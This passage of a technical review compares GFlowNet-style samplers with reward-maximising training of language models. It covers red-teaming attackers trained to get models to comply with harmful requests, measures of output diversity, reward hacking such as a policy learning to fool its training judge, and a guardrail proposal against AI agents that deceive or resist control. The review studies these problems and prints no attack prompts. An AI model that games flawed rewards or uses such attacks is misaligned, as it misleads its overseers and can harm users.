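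The English attacks worked about as well on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, but the Turkish ones lost much of their effect. Ozcam and colleagues suggest this is because the Turkish prompts were more alike. That would fit the REINFORCE result above, although the larger model may also handle Turkish better. Training with Llama Guard as the classifier instead of Qwen3Guard gave more successful but less varied attacks in Turkish, and the opposite in English.

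Liu and colleagues used red-teaming mainly to test whether GFlowRL, the method that estimates Z from each batch, stays stable when rewards are noisy and sparse. Their attacker receives a harmful request as input x and has to get the tested model to comply. Averaged over three tested models, including GPT-4.1-mini, the attacker trained with GFlowRL succeeded on 82.5% of requests in the AdvBench collection and 79.5% in HarmBench, compared with 80.1% and 75.0% for SEMA, the best earlier method. FlowRL did not converge and produced no usable attacker.

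HarmBench is probably a fairer test than AdvBench, because the AdvBench training and test sets seem to overlap. The paper lists 418 AdvBench requests for training and 520 for testing, but AdvBench has only 520 requests. With HarmBench's 159 requests, a success rate near 80% on one model has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the lead over SEMA is modest. Liu and colleagues did not report how varied the attacks were, so the experiment is evidence that the training is stable, but not that it finds more kinds of failure.

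They attribute FlowRL's failure to its learned Z. However, Lee and colleagues also learned Z and still obtained a usable, though inefficient, attacker. Z was easier to learn in their task because the attacker had a single target distribution, so Z was just one number.

### Prompts that improve performance

The same inference can look for helpful prompts. In Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GFLOWPO*, the hidden text is an instruction, such as one that tells a model how to classify film reviews, and the evidence is a small set of examples with known answers. The target is

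R(h) = (number of correct answers + ε) · π_ref(h | M)

where ε is a small constant that keeps R positive. M is a text that asks the reference model for an instruction and shows it some examples. A strict posterior would use the probability of the known answers, but Cho and colleagues found that this was only weakly related to accuracy on new questions.

Weighting instructions by the number of examples they get right makes the target distribution flat. An instruction that gets all 16 examples right has only twice the weight of one that gets eight right, and a difference of 0.7 in log-probability under the reference model cancels that advantage. An exact sampler would therefore produce many mediocre instructions. This matters less here than in red-teaming because the user needs only one good instruction and the method can keep the best one it finds during training, so variety is useful mainly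 for the search.

Off-policy training saves computation in this task. Testing an instruction means running the target model on every example, so the replay buffer stores the number of correct answers, and the method can reuse the instruction without testing it again. The method also changes M during training by adding two random past instructions and one of the best so far. This changes the prior, but recomputing π_ref(h | M) takes little time compared with repeating the test. Learning log Z was unstable here as well, so the method uses a smoothed batch estimate.

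On six text classification tasks with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method reached an average accuracy of 78.7%. PRL, which trains with GRPO, was next at 76.0%. The lead was larger on 24 tasks that require working out a rule from examples, at 65.0% compared with 57.7%. On MMLU, a search method called GEPA was slightly ahead, with 56.3% compared with 55.6%.

An ablation on ten text generation tasks separates the effects of old samples and the changing M. The table gives average accuracy.

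| | Fixed M | Changing M |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy training | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| Off-policy training | 75.2 | 80.2 |

Changing M to show the model its earlier instructions added 3.6 to 5.0 points, while replaying old samples added 0.8 points with a fixed M and 2.2 with a changing one. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing M, which requires no training.

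## Are the outputs more varied, and does that guard against flawed rewards?

Papers on GFlowNet training claim that it should produce a wider variety of good outputs than reward maximisation, and that errors in the reward should do less harm. Distinct plans and attack prompts are fairly easy to count, but variety in long reasoning is harder to judge because two solutions can differ in almost every sentence and still use the same method.

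### What the measures of variety miss

Embedding distance is a common measure of variety. A separate network turns each text into a vector, and the score is the average distance between pairs of vectors. Hu and colleagues used it for sentence continuations, where different wording usually means different content. But in mathematics, rewording a solution can change its vector a lot without changing the method.

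Counting distinct solutions requires a rule for when two solutions are the same. In BlocksWorld, a program can compare the lists of moves, but for a proof, a person or another model has to decide.

Many papers instead report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a given k, the score depends only on p, so a model that always uses one method gets the same score as an equally accurate model that switches between five. Pass@k rises when a model can occasionally solve more problems, which is useful but is weak evidence of variety on any one problem.

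For the fourth measure, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini rate the variety of solutions from 1 to 5 and averaged five runs. PPO scored 1.15, GRPO 1.21, FlowRL 2.64 and GFlowRL 3.93. They note that the gap of about 2.7 points between GFlowRL and the two maximisers is five times the judge's variance of 0.53. The standard deviation of 0.73 is a better comparison, and the gap is still nearly four times that.

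These figures are the most favourable to the claim that samplers reason in more varied ways. But the comparison has no score for the untrained model, so it cannot show whether GFlowRL added variety or just lost less of it. The target π_ref · exp(β r) gives no reason to expect more variety among correct solutions than the reference model has. It is also unclear how well a judge's single score distinguishes new methods from new wording.

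### Different wording or different methods

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this distinction. It counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently, or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Seventeen annotators compared 80 pairs of solutions, and two people judged each pair. The two agreed on 80% of pairs overall, but on only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so people do not always find the distinction clear either.

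Standard measures matched these labels poorly. Solutions share much of their text, such as the restated question, and this hides differences in method. Measures can also exaggerate differences in wording. Rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, along with similar local changes, was enough for both word overlap and embedding distance to place solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different ones.

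Lee and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 group correct solutions by approach. Its groupings matched the human labels on 85% of pairs, and conflicted with them on only two of the 64 pairs on which both annotators had agreed. Their main measure, coverage, is the expected number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions drawn at random. If 60 of a model's 64 correct solutions use one approach and four use another, coverage is 1.69, compared with 2.00 for an even split.

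They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems for 100 steps. Besides GRPO, they tested two methods designed to preserve variety. DQO rewards groups of answers whose embeddings differ. DIVER gives a correct answer a bonus if it shares few word sequences with the other answers or, in a second version, if it contains equations the other answers lack. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy and pass@32 on OlympiadBench.

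| Training | Accuracy (%) | Pass@32 (%) | Coverage, 3B | Coverage, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 60.3 | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 27.8 | 64.4 | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 26.5 | 63.9 | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, wording | 28.2 | 65.9 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3 | 66.7 | 1.88 | 1.57 |

Pass@32 rose under GRPO while the number of approaches fell, so the two measures can move in opposite directions. DQO and DIVER did no better than GRPO at preserving approaches. Across three training runs per method on the smaller model, their average coverage was between 1.61 and 1.75, compared with 1.71 for GRPO. DIVER's score for varied wording rose during training, as intended, but 80.6% of that rise came from larger differences between solutions that used the same approach.

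GRPO's exact optimum would also have the untrained model's coverage of 2.30. Coverage depends only on correct solutions, and the listed training settings include a KL penalty of weight 0.001. With that penalty and a reward of 0 or 1, the exact optimum keeps the reference model's proportions among correct solutions, which is why rare methods stay rare. The drop to 1.79 therefore comes from the path of training, sampling noise or an imprecise penalty, not from the target.

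By the same reasoning, a GFlowNet sampler that matched the stated target of FlowRL or GFlowRL would score 2.30 on this test, while one that had only learned to vary its wording would score lower. Lee and colleagues tested neither method, so the high judged scores above still need this check.

Variety of approach is useful where it exists. In another experiment, they compared sets of 16 solutions with the same average quality but a different number of approaches. Moving from one approach to four raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 58.1% to 64.9% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 65.2% to 71.6% for GPT-4o-mini. The problems all had at least three workable approaches. GSM8K has hardly any variety of method for training to preserve, since only nine of its 1,319 test problems met that condition, compared with about a third of the MATH training problems and almost half of OlympiadBench.

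### Other ways to prevent collapse

*Beyond Mode Collapse* introduces DMPO, which adds a distribution-matching loss to GRPO. For each group of answers to one prompt, DMPO computes two sets of proportions. The target proportions depend on exp(r/α), where α is a temperature, and the policy's proportions depend on exp(average log-probability per token). The added loss is the average squared difference between the two sets. DMPO doesn't need to estimate Z over all texts, because each set of proportions sums to one within the group.

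The main tests were optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, which have many valid answers but few good ones. The quality ratio compares each answer with a conventional solver's and counts invalid answers as zero. On problems presented as images, DMPO scored 43.1%, FlowRL 38.9% and GRPO 38.4%. On text problems, DMPO scored 43.9% and GRPO 40.1%. In the same paper's mathematics tests, FlowRL averaged 40.2% and GRPO 42.5%, whereas Zhu and colleagues reported that FlowRL did better than GRPO.

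These scores suggest that the model explored better during training, but they measure the quality of answers, so a model that wrote the same excellent route every time would score highest. DMPO's policy ended with lower entropy than GRPO's. The paper interprets this as "structured diversity", meaning confident steps within varied solutions, but a count of distinct solutions would be more convincing. Training on the matching term alone gave a quality ratio of 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO's.

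The paper also states that perfect matching would make the policy sample in proportion to exp(r/α). That claim leaves out the averaging over tokens, which makes the target far sharper than exp(r/α), as it does for FlowRL. Unlike FlowRL's target, this one has no reference factor, so two answers of equal length and reward should become equally likely if both appear in the same group.

Lee and colleagues also tried a more direct remedy, rewarding different approaches. During training, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model grouped the correct answers by approach, and answers in smaller groups earned a larger bonus. Measured with this model, coverage fell by 18% from the untrained model's level. Measured with GPT-5.2, which took no part in training, it fell by 38%, to 1.43, lower than after plain GRPO. The policy had learned to write solutions that only the training judge classified as different.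 So a reward for variety is also a flawed reward that training can exploit.

### Does moral reasoning need variety?

*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea that moral questions suit samplers better than mathematics does, because people can defend several answers to the same dilemma. It uses MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas. Experts wrote a list of weighted criteria for each case, such as considering everyone affected. The reward adds up the desirable criteria that an answer meets and subtracts the undesirable ones. One part of the benchmark uses practical dilemmas, and the other asks for reasoning within a given moral theory, such as utilitarianism.

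Using GPT-5 as the judge during training would have been too expensive, so Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate its judgments. The small model's judgments matched GPT-5's 87% of the time on the practical dilemmas and 69% on the theory questions. The table shows average scores over eight answers. DAPO refines GRPO with different clipping limits and a method for choosing useful prompts.

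| Training | Dilemmas, Qwen 7B | Dilemmas, Llama 8B | Theories, Qwen 7B | Theories, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GRPO | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

In every column, DAPO came first and FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO. GRPO and DAPO both maximise reward, yet the gap between them is larger than the gap between FlowRL and either one. Details of the training recipe therefore seem to matter more here than the choice between matching and maximising.

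The experiment does not show that moral reasoning needs no variety, because it compares the methods on average reward, which a maximiser is trained to raise and a sampler is designed to partly sacrifice. It would be fairer to check whether the eight answers included several defensible positions. The scores may also overstate progress if the small judge graded the final answers too, since it made enough mistakes on the theory questions for a model to exploit.

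To explain the result, Zhang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of 500 high-scoring answers to each of several questions. In the six cases they show, answers to mathematics problems formed several clusters and answers to moral dilemmas formed one. A single cluster would favour a reward-maximising method, but the phrasing study found embeddings unreliable for mathematics, and the two-dimensional plots distort distances further.

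In their case study, which is easier to interpret, a fashion blogger must decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++ each produced two answers. All six compared the same two options, then recommended an honest, constructive review and a private conversation with the brand. The scoring criteria may encourage this pattern, because one thorough answer that mentions every consideration can satisfy most of the criteria. If the reward favours one template, so will a sampler that matches the reward.

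### The argument from robustness

Learned rewards become less accurate as training proceeds. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain that a reward model learns from a limited set of texts, while the policy produces texts less and less like them. The reward model then has to extrapolate, and the policy can exploit its errors, which is known as reward hacking.

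Hu and colleagues argue that matching the whole distribution protects against flawed rewards, because the sampler does not settle on one high-scoring text. They give PPO's failure at arithmetic as an example, and suggest that varied sampling could help prevent reward hacking more generally. They cite *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) as theoretical support.

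That paper proves that adding an entropy bonus to the reward is equivalent to preparing for the worst case within a certain set of other rewards. The same argument works for a KL penalty. Let Δ(h) be the amount by which the reward overstates the true value of text h. Suppose that the average of exp(β Δ(h)) over the reference model's texts is at most 1. A standard inequality then gives

Σ_h π(h) Δ(h) ≤ (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_ref)

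The left side is the average overstatement under the policy. Subtracting both sides from the average reward shows that the true average reward is at least J(π), the penalised objective. Maximising J therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the true average reward.

The condition on Δ severely limits this guarantee. If the reference model produces a text once in a million samples, the guarantee holds only if the reward overstates that text's value by at most log(10⁶)/β. This limit is 2.8 when β is 5, 0.92 when β is 15, and 0.014 when β is 1,000. Eysenbach and Levine also stress that their guarantee covers only rewards that are not much lower than the training reward, and that robustness requires a relatively large entropy bonus.

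In their simulated robot experiments, policies trained with the bonus learned several routes to a goal and often got around a new obstacle, while ordinary policies kept hitting it. Their direct test of reward errors is less informative because the winning method had trained on the same objective that the test measures. The worst-case reward in that test is r − log π, and its average is the expected reward plus the entropy.

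Suppose an exact sampler draws from the target π_ref · exp(β r)/Z, where every ordinary answer has a reward of 1 but a fault in the grader gives one useless text a reward of 2. The reference model writes this text once in a million samples. The exact sampler writes it with the following probability.

| β | Probability of the useless text |
|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
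| 15 | 77% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

The sampler is well protected against flawed rewards at low β, but at β = 20 it behaves like a reward maximiser. A perfectly trained PPO policy with the matching KL penalty would have the same probabilities, so the protection comes from the reference model and a modest β. A GFlowNet loss adds no protection at the optimum. Length normalisation, which can raise the effective β into the thousands, removes almost all of the protection.

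Rewards of 0 or 1 are safer in one respect, because text that a checker wrongly accepts gets the same reward as a correct answer, so raising β never makes it more likely relative to correct answers. Wrongly accepted text is most dangerous on hard problems. If the model finds a correct solution once in a million attempts but uses a trick that fools the checker once in every ten thousand, 99% of the accepted answers use the trick, and an exact sampler reproduces that proportion.

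### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when a KL penalty is enough to protect against reward errors of any size. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They treated the reward as true value plus error, and found that whether the penalty is enough depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

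A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reward's error exceeds a million with probability 10⁻¹² on the reference model's outputs. A policy that produces such outputs with probability 10⁻⁵, and otherwise copies the reference model, has a KL divergence of about 0.00015 from it. Yet its average reward rises by at least 10, with no gain in true value. More extreme errors would allow the same rise at an even smaller divergence. If errors above t have probability e^(−t) instead, the same rise requires a divergence of about 10, however large the errors are.

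Kwa and colleagues call the first outcome catastrophic Goodhart. When the reward is heavy-tailed, a sampler has no target distribution at all, because Z, the average of exp(β r) over the reference model's texts, is infinite at every positive β. With a finite set of texts, Z is finite, but the few texts with the largest errors can make up most of it.

They prove that weakening the penalty raises true value without limit if the errors and true value are independent, both are light-tailed, and true value has no upper bound. Independence is a strong assumption, and they think real reward models probably violate it.

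They also tested two open reward models for heavy tails, using 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts generated by Llama 2. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one of the random-token tests was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and had a log-probability of about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. In a target distribution, this sequence would have more probability than all average-scoring text combined only if β were above about 700, which is possible with very weak penalties or length normalisation.

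A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. This applies to correctness rewards and to most posteriors in earlier sections, where the evidence is a probability and can't exceed 1. Such posteriors can still be badly wrong, as they were for arithmetic with GPT-J, because the reference model's own probabilities were flawed.

### What happens in practice

Training never reaches the exact optimum, so a sampler could still be more or less robust than a maximiser in practice. Off-policy exploration helps to find rare good texts, but also rare texts that exploit the reward, and a replay buffer keeps both. Ordinary reward hacking occurred in GFlowNet experiments, for example when the image sampler collapsed into meaningless text and when the red-teaming attacker fooled a hate-speech classifier.

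A fair comparison would train a sampler and a KL-penalised maximiser on the same faulty reward, with the same target and starting data, and grade both with a better reward that neither was trained on. The arithmetic experiment falls short because worked solutions in the replay buffer account for much of the GFlowNet's success. The two-judge experiment used this kind of grading but tested only reward maximisation.

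Variety does help when someone can check the outputs afterwards. In the example with β = 15, the useless text has a probability of 77%, but ten independent samples include at least one ordinary answer 93% of the time. A maximiser that always wrote the useless text would give the checker no ordinary answer to choose. Allowing for such later checks was the original reason for sampling molecules in proportion to their scores.

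### Samplers of explanations

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues draw on a related idea in their proposal for safer AI, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worry that AI agents trained to pursue goals or please people may learn to deceive people or resist control. They propose Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could also serve as a guardrail, blocking another system's action if the estimated probability of harm were too high.

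Ideally, such a system would weigh theories by their posterior probability. Suppose three theories fit the data, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the chance that an action causes harm is 0.1% under the first, 2% under the second and 90% under the third. A system that used only the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1%, while averaging over all three gives 9.7%. If a sampler missed the third theory, the estimate would be 0.7%, and the guardrail might let the action through. The samples need to be varied so that the estimate includes unlikely theories under which the action is dangerous.

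There are too many possible theories to list, so amortised inference is a natural candidate for approximating the posterior over them. Scoring theories by how well they explain data also avoids rewarding the system for answers that people like. But someone still has to supply the prior and the probability of the data under each theory, and errors in either would carry over into the posterior.

The experiments with language models offer limited support. GFlowNet losses can train models to sample hidden texts, and these samples are sometimes more varied than those of maximisers. But samplers also missed rare kinds of attack, the error that would matter most for a guardrail. Zhao and colleagues could measure such errors in infilling because they had exact samples from the posterior. With real scientific data, nobody has an exact sample of the true posterior over theories, so a missing explanation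 would be much harder to detect.
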